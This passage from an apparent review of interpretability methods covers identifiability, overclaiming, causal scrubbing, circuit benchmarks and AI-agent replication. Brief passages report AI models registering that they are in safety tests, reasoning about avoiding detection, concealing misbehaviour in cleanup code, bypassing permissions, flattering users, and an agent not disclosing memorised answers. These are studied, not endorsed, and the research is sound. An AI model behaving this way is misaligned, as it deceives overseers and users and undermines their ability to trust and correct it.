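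In that case, researchers can run the experiment, so the third premise fails too. The argument is stronger against causal abstraction with unrestricted maps, because the theorem guarantees that some map will make the algorithm and the network agree perfectly on every permitted interchange intervention. More of these interventions cannot rule out an algorithm, so researchers would have to limit the maps or use another test. The map that Sutter and colleagues trained did fail on names it had not been trained on, but the theorem still guarantees that some map works for those names too.

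Passing a test therefore gives no reason to prefer an explanation over rivals that pass it equally well, but the broader sceptical conclusion does not follow in general. Researchers can still know whatever the surviving explanations have in common, just as the observer of a + b knows the sum. In the redundant network, for example, all three explanations correctly predict that ablating both components stops the output.

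### Replies and their costs

Researchers can restrict the class of explanations, for example by allowing only linear maps or by preferring the smallest circuit. In Sutter and colleagues' experiment, linear maps followed the course of training, which counts in their favour. But linear maps miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. In the small networks that Méloux and colleagues studied, preferring sparse explanations did not narrow the candidates to one. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an explanation in favour of a completely different one.

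For dictionaries of features, mathematicians have worked out restrictions that guarantee uniqueness. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) reviews a classical condition based on the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If at most k features are active at once, a vector has only one such description when

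spark > 2k

The dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), which allowed two descriptions of (3, 4), has a spark of 3, so it meets the condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2. If the condition holds and the feature activations are varied enough, the dictionary itself is also unique, up to order and scale. These guarantees assume that the network's activations are sparse sums of dictionary vectors, which is part of what researchers hoped to find out.

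Another approach uses data in which known factors vary. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes SAEs trained on the differences between the activations of paired texts. Under stated assumptions, this method provably recovers the concepts that change between the texts, up to order and scale. A method guaranteed to recover only mixtures of the concepts would be a problem for steering, because a vector meant to change sentiment might also change every other concept.

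With this method, however, researchers learn only about the variation in their data. Joshi and colleagues note that it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. Researchers also have to collect suitable pairs, which makes the method less useful for finding concepts nobody had thought of.

A third reply is to accept several explanations as equivalent. Physicists do this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but give the same predictions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) supports this view, having found structurally different circuits that implemented the same function in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether its own rival circuits could replace one another and found that they could not. Researchers therefore have to test for equivalence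 in each case. Even when explanations are equivalent, researchers can no longer claim to have found the one place where the network does something, which is what an engineer needs to know before removing a component.

The most permissive reply is to judge explanations by how well they support prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues note that the developers of distributed alignment search defended it partly on these grounds when critics called its results illusions. Geiger and colleagues also appeal to generalisation and prediction. They compare the problem with an old one in philosophy, where "triviality arguments" persuaded many people that being able to map a physical system's states onto those of a computation is not enough to show that the system implements it. A map that is fitted to some inputs and also works on new ones has at least passed a test that memorisation would fail.

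This standard is hard to meet in practice, but it doesn't require the explanation to describe the network's own algorithm. A flexible map can also learn to do the task itself, and even some of the linear maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments were more accurate than the network they were supposed to describe. If different templates activate different circuits, as Wu, Tonin and Cevher found, an explanation that allows good control over one phrasing of a request may also fail on another.

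## Claims worded more strongly than their evidence

Researchers can run a sound experiment and still overclaim when they write it up. The table pairs six common kinds of overclaim with wordings that the evidence would support. Most of the examples come from studies described above, but the binding-site figures are invented.

| Overclaim | Defensible wording |
|---|---|
| "Layer 12 encodes sentiment." | "A linear probe predicts sentiment from layer 12 with 92 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing." |
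| "We found the circuit for indirect objects." | "With the other heads mean-ablated and the MLPs left in place, these 26 heads keep 87 per cent of the logit difference." |
| "This is the model's honesty feature." | "This direction separates the honest answers in our dataset from the dishonest ones." |
| "The map finds the binding site, as the figure shows." | "The map's peak overlapped the binding site in 50 of 1,000 sequences. The figure shows one of the 50." |
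| "Language models rule out the repeated name." | "GPT-2 small does this on the sentence patterns we tested." |
| "Batch normalisation works by reducing internal covariate shift." | "Batch normalisation speeds up training. We suspect that it reduces internal covariate shift, but we have not tested this." |

### Verbs, articles and labels

A probe can establish that sentiment is decodable from a layer. Researchers who then write that the layer "encodes" sentiment invite readers to assume that the network uses the information, which only an intervention could show. The word "stores" causes a similar problem. Joshi and colleagues describe an unnamed paper in which researchers traced and edited factual knowledge. The researchers sometimes wrote that certain components "mediate" the model's predictions, which fits the evidence from an intervention. Elsewhere they wrote that the components "store"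 facts, which an edit cannot establish, since edits also work in layers where tracing does not locate the fact.

Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only "is decodable from". Joshi and colleagues classify the word inconsistently. They treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, the highest level of the causal ladder, in the rules for their audit of published claims, but as a claim about association, the lowest level, in their checklist for authors. Authors can avoid the ambiguity by saying what they measured.

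Calling a finding "the circuit" suggests that no other circuit produces the behaviour. Patching and ablation don't rule out alternatives, and in the indirect-object task other heads took over when researchers removed the main ones. The phrase may just mean "the circuit we found", as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, but someone who reads only the abstract can't tell. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by writing "a circuit" in the title of their indirect-object paper.

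Labels borrowed from human psychology can imply a claim that nobody has argued for. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, call such labels suggestive definitions. Their examples include "thought vectors" and techniques named "curiosity" and "fear". They would still allow such terms, which can point to a useful source of ideas, but they note that once a suggestive term has a technical meaning, later authors confuse readers whether they keep the term or replace it.

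The label a researcher gives a learned feature also depends on the examples used. Suppose the honest answers in a dataset are more formal than the dishonest ones. The direction that separates honest from dishonest answers will also separate formal from informal ones, so "formality feature" would fit the data just as well. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing such a label on several datasets, including some in which the two properties vary independently.

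A recent example is Anthropic's announcement *A global workspace in language models* (2026), about patterns of activation in its model Claude. Each pattern corresponds to a word and can be active when Claude is not writing that word. Anthropic describes the word as being "on its mind" and calls the patterns "internal thoughts". It also reports that Claude tends to name these words when asked what it is thinking about. Researchers can state this interesting finding without deciding whether a language model has a mind. Four days later, the news site Tom's Hardware published the headline *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'* (Martindale, 2026), which attributes the claim to Anthropic and puts "thoughts" in quotation marks that the announcement sometimes omits.

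### Selected examples in genomics

Researchers who show only their successes can make an unreliable method look reliable. If a method finds the right answer in 5 per cent of 1,000 cases, they have 50 good examples to choose from and need only two or three for a figure.

*Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines how common this problem is in genomic research. It covers 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 that applied interpretability methods to genes, proteins and related data. A language model extracted the details, and one author checked 100 papers and agreed with 98 per cent of its answers. In 86 per cent of the papers, researchers used a single interpretability method. Nearly half relied on looking at the results to see whether they made sense, and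 only 2.81 per cent included laboratory experiments to check them. Most reported one to three successes, usually without saying how many other cases the researchers had examined.

Zhou and colleagues then tested for problems that such examples might not show. They trained three kinds of model to predict whether a transcription factor, a protein that helps switch genes on or off, binds to a given stretch of DNA. They used five attribution methods to score each position in the sequence, then measured how much the highest-scoring region overlapped with the known binding site, with 1 meaning a perfect overlap.

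Zhou and colleagues chose the factors CTCF and MAX as easy cases. In one of the models, the median overlap for CTCF was above 0.5 for every method, but the medians for MAX and GATA1 were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. For SP1 and TBP, the overlap was close to zero in the vast majority of sequences. Zhou and colleagues could still find sequences where a map's peak fell exactly on the binding site, and a paper that showed only those would have hidden the failures.

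The methods also disagreed with one another. The highest average rank correlation between any two was 0.373. Zhou and colleagues add that methods agree on "fewer than half" of the most important positions, which overstates the disagreement. They divided the number of positions on both methods' top-20 lists by the number on either list. The highest average for any two methods was 0.494, which corresponds to about 13 shared positions out of 20.

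An attribution map can disagree with biology because of the model rather than the attribution method. SP1 binds in regions rich in the DNA letters G and C, so a model might predict its binding from the overall share of those letters. A map that did not highlight the binding site would then be faithful to the model, even though it would mislead a biologist.

### One model, and explanations nobody tested

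Researchers often study one model and make claims about language models in general, which is risky. Patrawala and colleagues found a correction between neighbouring layers in Llama 3 but not in GPT-2. A researcher who had studied only Llama 3 might have called it a property of transformers.

The word "generalise" can make a claim sound stronger than its evidence. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that it has a technical sense, doing well on new examples from the same source, and a looser one, working in a new setting. They criticise the phrase "dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer" because the classifier had low error on test images that resembled its training images, whereas a dermatologist has to deal with varied and unpredictable circumstances.

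Lipton and Steinhardt's main example of speculation presented as explanation is Ioffe and Szegedy's claim that batch normalisation works by reducing internal covariate shift. Ioffe and Szegedy never specified how to measure the shift, so readers could not check the claim. Later authors nevertheless repeated it as fact, in one case after the words "It is well-known that". Santurkar and colleagues eventually measured the shift and found evidence against the claim.

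Lipton and Steinhardt accept speculation that is clearly labeled. They praise the paper that introduced dropout for keeping its long comparison between the technique and sexual reproduction in a section headed "Motivation". They also list their own lapses. Steinhardt once wrote that high-dimensional data give an attacker more room, without running any experiment on the effect of dimension, and explains that they had been reluctant to label a core part of an argument as speculative.

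### Two audits of published claims

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often wording exceeds evidence. In a pilot study of 50 papers from 2021 to 2026, they extracted 186 claims and placed each on the causal ladder twice, once by its method and once by its wording. For methods, they classed probing as association and patching as intervention. For wording, they classed "predicts" as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual.

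Of the 185 scored claims, 99 (53.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 44 to 63 per cent) had wording above the level of their method. One other claim rested on conceptual analysis and received no score. Most of the 99 were one level too high, as when researchers report a patching result as "the circuit". Of all the claims, 12.4 per cent were two levels too high, as when researchers report a probing result with "encodes". The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain it. In 12 of the 99 cases, the gap came only from a definite article or a conventional verb. If these count as acceptable, the rate falls to 87 of 185, or 47.0 per cent.

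The result depends heavily on the coder. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main figures with some human oversight, and seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then recoded the claims under fixed instructions. Their rates ran from 34 to 66 per cent, a wider range than the confidence interval, which reflects only the choice of papers. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was 42 per cent the second time. The models' agreement about the wording was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which is below the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. Language models trained on the same literature may also share mistakes.

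The coding rules were also strict. "May encode" counted as "encodes", because Joshi and colleagues wanted to measure what a hurried reader might take away. They did not choose the papers at random, so neither percentage is an estimate for the whole field. They also warn against citing the result as evidence that the papers' findings are unreliable. In one of the papers, researchers claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm. That claim counted as too strong under the rules, but several other groups have replicated the work.

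Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined whether researchers state the assumptions that connect their evidence to a causal claim. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch does not open a path the network does not normally use. A large patching effect cannot confirm this assumption.

One coder searched ten papers chosen to represent four lines of research. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. In five, the researchers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else would have to be true. The coder seems to have been too harsh on at least one paper, recording that the indirect-object study had no test that could count against its assumptions. Wang and colleagues had tested whether their circuit was complete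 and reported that it failed the hardest version of the test.

Two people then coded 30 papers and again recorded no dedicated identification section. But they worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract would hardly ever mention such a section even if the paper had one. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the coders did not read the full texts, yet write in their abstract that "dedicated identification sections are absent". They could defensibly have written that the coders found no sign of one in the abstracts. The coders also agreed only weakly on whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions.

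### An announcement and the paper behind it

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that turns activations into sentences. One copy of a language model, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation vector. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to recover the vector from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out that this objective does not require the description to match the activation in meaning. They found that the descriptions became more informative during training but also contained invented details.

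The researchers used the method to look for signs that Claude registers being in a safety test even when it doesn't write this. They acknowledge that they cannot check the method's descriptions against the truth, because a model's beliefs are unobservable, so they relied on indirect evidence. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for tests than for real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic.

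Anthropic used stronger language in its announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". It wrote that the method "revealed" that a model was thinking about how to avoid detection, and that the method indicates Claude is aware of being evaluated on 26 per cent of the problems in a coding benchmark. The 26 per cent is the share of problems for which the generated descriptions expressed such awareness. For ordinary conversations, the figure was below 1 per cent.

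That difference is informative, but the suspicion may come from the verbaliser, which is also a language model. If an activation carries information about an artificial-looking scenario, the verbaliser might itself infer that the scenario is a test. Making the scenario more realistic would then reduce the mentions of testing whether or not the original model had inferred this.

Anthropic also wrote in the announcement that the method shows Claude planning rhymes in advance. In the paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, converting the edit into a change in the activations, and checking whether the rhyme changed. The rhyme changed about half the time, sometimes with odd results. This supports the claim that the activations influence the rhyme, but less clearly than the announcement suggests.

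The announcement and the paper differ in degree. Anthropic included a section on limitations in the announcement, with an example of an invented phrase, and in several places wrote "suggest" instead of "reveal". The paper concludes that the method can identify awareness that a model does not express, which is nearly as strong a claim as the announcement makes.

Three of the same researchers later helped test such tools in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). They gave an AI agent a transcript of a model's behaviour and asked whether a change to the prompt would alter that behaviour. To find the correct answers, they made each change and sampled 30 responses. Some agents could also query a tool that reads activations, such as a sparse autoencoder or the new method. None of these agents predicted better than an agent that had only the transcript.

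Karvonen and colleagues apply this result to the safety reports that Anthropic publishes with its models. They quote one statement that a model "knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior" and another that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. The second is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it viewed the act as illegitimate, which nobody has shown by reading activations. They conclude that causal claims drawn from these tools are only suggestive, but they still consider the tools valuable, partly because the behaviours in their test were simpler than those in the safety reports.

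### The case against blanket scepticism

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that it is wiser to judge the research claim by claim than to dismiss the whole field, as readers who have seen many overclaims may start to do. Neural networks were once unfashionable too, and Potts worries about steering people away from work that turns out to matter.

Some sceptics hold that a faithful explanation of a large network would be too complex for anyone to use. Potts replies that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This is a good reason to keep trying but a weaker reason to expect success, because full access to a network does not determine which of several equally good explanations to prefer.

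Potts lists counterexamples to the claim by other sceptics that interpretability has not improved any models. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find an image classifier that was among the best of its time. The discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of language model. These cases show that the research has been useful, but an explanation can be useful without being correct.

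Potts concedes more on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had analysed the model's circuits or activations. But Potts is inconsistent in not crediting interpretability with this informal analysis, because Potts's list of the field's successes includes informal analysis of how networks behave. Lipton and Steinhardt had called "interpretability" a suitcase word, one that packs several meanings together, and here the choice of meaning affects the verdict on the field.

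Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved closer to practical safety work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift from trying to understand networks completely to monitoring models and investigating incidents of unwanted behaviour. The shift is not itself evidence of success, but the method for turning activations into sentences has produced at least one finding that can be checked without trusting its descriptions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language. This led researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers in the original language.

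## Ways of checking an explanation

The search of Claude's training data was a good check because it did not rely on the method that had suggested the answer. Researchers can apply other checks to many kinds of explanation. A false explanation can pass any one of them, but it is less likely to pass several that go wrong for different reasons.

### Predictions fixed in advance

Researchers can write down what an explanation implies about an experiment nobody has run yet, and then run it. Leavitt and Morcos show how much depends on the wording. Their example is the idea that networks rely on feature-selective neurons, which respond to one kind of thing more than to others. They take it through four versions:

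1. Selective neurons are the foundation of how a network works. No experiment could refute this, because nobody has defined "foundation".
2. If selectivity is important, the network should contain selective neurons. This is testable, but some neurons may be selective by chance, and finding them does not show that the network needs them.
3. If the network needs selective neurons to reach its best accuracy, ablating them should lower its accuracy.
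4. Ablating neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a direction spread over many neurons should do more damage.

The fourth version is the most informative. Ablating almost any neurons might lower accuracy a little, but few other explanations would predict a loss concentrated on round objects. It also includes a rival explanation and the result that would favour it. Both experiments remove something, so the fourth version does not seem to separate necessity from sufficiency, although Leavitt and Morcos say it does. They themselves note that ablating single neurons cannot test sufficiency.

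A correct prediction is weak evidence for an explanation if a rival explanation implies the same result. Researchers can also make a prediction look correct by computing several measures and reporting only the one that came out as expected, so they should choose the measure and the threshold beforehand.

### Causal scrubbing

Most explanations have several parts, and Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test them all together. Researchers draw the explanation as a diagram of simple calculations and match each calculation to a part of the network. Suppose the input is three numbers. The researchers think that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D combines the two checks into "yes" if either succeeds. They think a fourth part, C, is irrelevant. The test has four steps:

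1. Pick an input at random, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. Work backwards from the output. Replace the activation of each part in the diagram with its activation on another input that gives the same result for that part's calculation. A's activation can come from (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3.
3. Replace everything the explanation treats as irrelevant with activations from random inputs. This includes C, and also any effect of the second and third numbers on A.
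4. Let the network finish its calculation with these activations. Repeat for many inputs and average the loss.

If the explanation is right, the swaps remove nothing the network needs, and the loss should stay the same. The score is

(L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_normal)

where L_shuffled is the loss after shuffling the correct labels. A score of 1 means that the network did as well as usual on average.

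Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that classifies sequences of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It named three attention heads and described what each one checks. This explanation scored 88 per cent with an added account of where two of the heads get their information, 84 per cent with an account of the third head instead, and 72 per cent with both. More detailed explanations allow more swaps, so they have more chances to fail, and a vague explanation can score well because it rules out little.

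In a second model, Redwood Research tested the usual account of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. The account recovered only 35 per cent of the performance. Several revisions raised this to 86 per cent, but the researchers made them in response to earlier results, so the revised account still needed a test on new predictions.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) describes a false explanation that gets a perfect score. A model has to add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1. It adds them correctly but then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false explanation is that the model ignores the last number. To test this, researchers replace the last number with a random one:

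| Last number | Replacement | Error | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | ¼ |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | ¼ |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | ¼ |
| −1 | 1 | 4 | ¼ |

The swaps lower the error in some cases and raise it equally in others, so the average error is still 2. Shuffled labels give an average error of 6, so the score is 100 per cent. Comparing the errors case by case would expose the mistake, and the post recommends this instead of relying on the average.

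Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data. If every positive review in a dataset is long, an explanation based on length permits the same swaps as one based on sentiment. And it cannot show how a part does its job if the diagram gives only the result, such as "sorts the list". A reply to *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* points out that researchers can often fix this by breaking the job into steps, since a diagram of one sorting method would then fail on a network that used another. The reply also suggests treating the score as a test of one aggressive prediction, which may be correct even if the explanation is false.

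### Known algorithms and shared benchmarks

Researchers can test a method for explaining neural networks by running it on a network whose algorithm they already know and comparing the result with that algorithm. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, produces such networks by turning a short program into the weights of a transformer. InterpBench, from 2024, instead trains networks in a way that pushes their internal calculations towards a chosen algorithm. A pass shows that the method can recover that kind of algorithm from that kind of network.

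Ordinary training may produce much messier networks than those built for testing, with redundant parts and several concepts sharing the same units. The more tightly researchers control what a network learns, the better they know the right answer, but the less the network may resemble the ones they want to explain. A method's failure on a controlled network is therefore usually more informative than its success, because there is little reason to trust a method on messy networks if it misses an algorithm in a tidy one.

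*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that includes one network of this kind and four ordinary language models. One of its two parts compares methods for finding circuits. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing arithmetic, and answering two kinds of multiple-choice question. Researchers submit their circuits for scoring on private test data, which for the indirect-object task includes names that aren't in the public data.

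For a circuit C in a network N, the benchmark computes

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to an altered prompt, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A circuit with f = 1 prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full network does. Mueller and colleagues compute f for circuits containing between 0.1 and 100 per cent of the network's connections, so that nobody can improve a result by choosing a convenient size. They report the area under the curve of f as CPR and the area between the curve and 1 as CMD.

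CPR is higher when a circuit includes components that help produce the right answer. It can be well above 1 because a circuit may leave out components that work against that answer. One method scored 3.20 with Gemma 2 on the indirect-object task, so on average its circuits favoured the right answer about three times as strongly as the full model did. Such circuits are useful for finding what promotes an answer, but they describe the model poorly. CMD, for which 0 is best, is worse for circuits that exaggerate the model's preference.

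*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for these methods and for new ones from three teams. The table shows some of the established methods, which are versions of edge attribution patching (EAP), a method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. The "IG" versions average gradients over several steps, as integrated gradients does. AUROC measures how well a method ranks the connections in the known circuit above the others.

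| Method | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 small (CMD, lower is better) | Qwen 2.5 (CMD, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, altered prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

A method's success on the ordinary models is a poor guide to its rank on the known circuit, and vice versa. EAP-IG on inputs did almost perfectly on both ordinary models but came last of the four EAP methods on the known circuit. EAP with mean ablation did comparatively well on the known circuit but worst on the ordinary models. The artificial network may be the reason, but the two scores also measure different things, and the CMD test uses altered prompts, which puts the mean-ablation version at a disadvantage.

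Some new entries did well in some settings and poorly in others. A method that scores whole paths through the network had a CMD of 0.02 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen 2.5. Another method discards connections whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of the data. Its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.08 in most settings but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, where the best established method scored 0.09.

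A good score also does not show what a circuit's parts do or whether the circuit needs all of them. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied formal tests to published circuits and found that removing 20 per cent of the connections from two of the circuits hardly affected how well those circuits approximated the model.

The other part of MIB tests whether researchers can locate a variable, such as the order of two names, in a model's activations. Mueller and colleagues found that distributed alignment search did best and that SAE features did no better than plain neurons. They take the clear differences between methods as evidence of real progress in the field. That seems fair for locating components, which is what the benchmark measures.

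### Usefulness on a practical task

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later concluded from its low scores that measuring faithfulness no longer seemed very important. In a review posted under the Redwood Research article, Shlegeris wrote that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any model beyond toy size, and recommended judging research on model internals by its performance on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements people use to check its work.

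Researchers can compare an interpretability method with the simplest other method that could do the same job, using a task with a measurable result. Both methods should get the same data and a similar amount of tuning. If the interpretability method does better, studying the network's internals added something. The comparison can mislead if researchers choose a weak alternative or give it less information, as when SAE probes could read every token but the methods they were compared with could read only the last one.

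Tools meant to help people have to be tested with people, because an attribution map can look informative to its users without improving their judgement. Leavitt and Morcos cite one experiment in which attribution maps did not help people predict a network's answers, and another in which they helped only slightly.

This position is close to the pragmatic interpretability that Joshi and colleagues describe. In the version Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2025, researchers choose test tasks on which success would mean progress towards their ultimate goal, so they don't have to rely on internal measures such as reconstruction error or naming scores. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is informative about the ultimate goal only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test but fail later.

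The objection matters most for rare and dangerous behaviour, because developers cannot test a monitor on many real examples of it. It matters less for a spam filter that developers can retest every week. Practical success is also a weak test of whether an explanation is true. A useful detector may rely on a confound, and a correct explanation of how GPT-2 chooses between two names may have no practical use.

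### Replication by people and by AI agents

In a replication, other researchers repeat a study, ideally with their own code and new data. If they get the same result, chance, programming errors and selective reporting become less likely explanations for it. A replication on the same kind of data does little to rule out a confound, so repeating a study under changed conditions is usually more informative than repeating it exactly.

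A second team can also confirm an observation but reject what people inferred from it. In 2017, Radford and colleagues found a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict text. Leavitt and Morcos describe a follow-up in which Donnelly and Roegiest ablated this "sentiment neuron" and found that the network could still detect and label sentiment almost as well. The network therefore hardly depends on the neuron, even though the neuron does respond to sentiment.

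AI agents can now run such experiments too, and researchers often test the agents by checking whether they reproduce published findings. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show why this is a poor test. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each one does. The agent chose its own experiments, making about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then matched the agent's descriptions with the published ones.

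The agent appeared competitive with human researchers, but a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments did about as well. The comparison scored only the final answer, so the agent got no credit for testing its hypotheses on new prompts.

The published answers were not always reliable. One paper described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases, so an agent that correctly questioned the label would have lost marks.

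Claude had also memorised at least one of the answers. When asked about the indirect-object circuit, it listed specific heads and their published roles without running any experiments. For a different circuit, it guessed an algorithm close to the published one. The agent never mentioned recognising the indirect-object task during its analysis and mostly avoided the original paper's terms, so a reader of its reports could have missed the memorisation.

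Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent used its evidence by mixing the experimental results with shuffled versions of the same results. Performance fell sharply once the shuffled share exceeded 70 per cent, so memory alone cannot explain the agent's success. Performance barely changed when the share was lower. The agent may have found the signal despite the noise, or it may have filled the gaps from memory.

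Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's predictions nearly unchanged. They swap the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) and, separately, those that determine what it passes on (OV). The distance between two heads is

½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much a swap changes the predicted probabilities of the next token. They then score how well an agent has sorted the heads into groups. If a head's average distance is a to the rest of its own group and b to the nearest other group, its score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a good grouping has a high average.

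| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent (mean) | Fixed results only (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking entities | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping, and groupings that scored better tended to agree more with the published ones, except in Pythia. Results varied from run to run, and on acronyms the best run of each system scored 0.30, above the published groups. But even the published groups score far below 1, so heads that researchers grouped together are often not very interchangeable. The test scores only the grouping, so an agent could sort the heads correctly and describe every group wrongly without lowering its score. Haklay and colleagues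 call the test a proof of concept.

### Rules for reporting

Reporting rules make it easier for readers to see which checks a claim has passed. Lin and Liu propose five for papers that use causal language:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that supports it, such as activation patching.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each.
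4. For every core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain what would be left of the conclusions if the key assumptions failed.

They apply the rules to Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit. The first assumption would be that the circuit includes every path the model uses for the task. Wang and colleagues would then report the result of their hardest completeness test as evidence against that assumption. Under the fifth rule, they would have to state which part of their claim still holds, which is that the 26 heads reproduce most of the behaviour but may leave out part of the mechanism.

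Lin and Liu also explain why common scores cannot replace this list. For example, ablating a small group of neurons may have no effect either because the model does not use the concept or because it spreads the concept over many other neurons, and the score is the same in both cases.

Some researchers see the field as engineering and might think such rules are unnecessary. Lin and Liu reply that a paper doesn't have to follow them if it makes no causal claims. They are more concerned that authors will paste in standard paragraphs, and they want reviewers to look for real tests.

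The checklist of Joshi and colleagues has seven items and requires less. Researchers state exactly what they measured, which level of the causal ladder their method reaches and which level their claim needs. If the claim needs a higher level, they run a stronger experiment or weaken the wording. They then list the alternative explanations they have not ruled out, what they varied to test robustness (such as prompts, random seeds or the type of ablation), and where the result applies (for example, "GPT-2 small, English subject-verb agreement"). Joshi and colleagues say that they do not want to discourage exploratory work. Both sets of rules improve the description of the evidence, but a careful description does not remove confounds from an experiment.

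### One claim through the checks

A researcher might claim that layer 12 of a language model "stores the sentiment of the sentence" when the only evidence so far is a probe that correctly classifies 92 per cent of a balanced set of film reviews. On the checklist, this is evidence of association, which is too weak to support the word "stores".

To justify a stronger claim, the researchers need an intervention, but an easy mistake would guarantee that the test succeeds. If they replace the whole residual stream after layer 12, at every token, with the one from a review of the opposite sentiment, the model will produce the other review's output. The same would happen at any layer, because everything the later layers receive comes through the residual stream. The probe has a similar weakness, since the vector it reads includes what all the earlier layers added. To support a claim about layer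 12 in particular, the researchers must replace only what that layer adds.

The researchers therefore ask the model to complete "Overall, the film was" and measure the logit of "good" minus the logit of "bad". They write down two predictions. Replacing layer 12's contribution with the one from a review of the opposite sentiment should move this difference at least halfway towards the other review's value. If the replacement comes from a review of the same sentiment but a different kind of film, the difference should hardly change.

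| Check | Supports the claim | Weakens it | Narrows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random layers with trained word vectors | The probe does much worse on them | The probe does about as well, so the words alone may explain its accuracy | The trained layer is ahead only on sentences such as "not good at all" |
| The two predictions | Both come true, and swaps at other layers do much less | The opposite-sentiment swap does almost nothing | Layers 9 to 15 all have similar effects |
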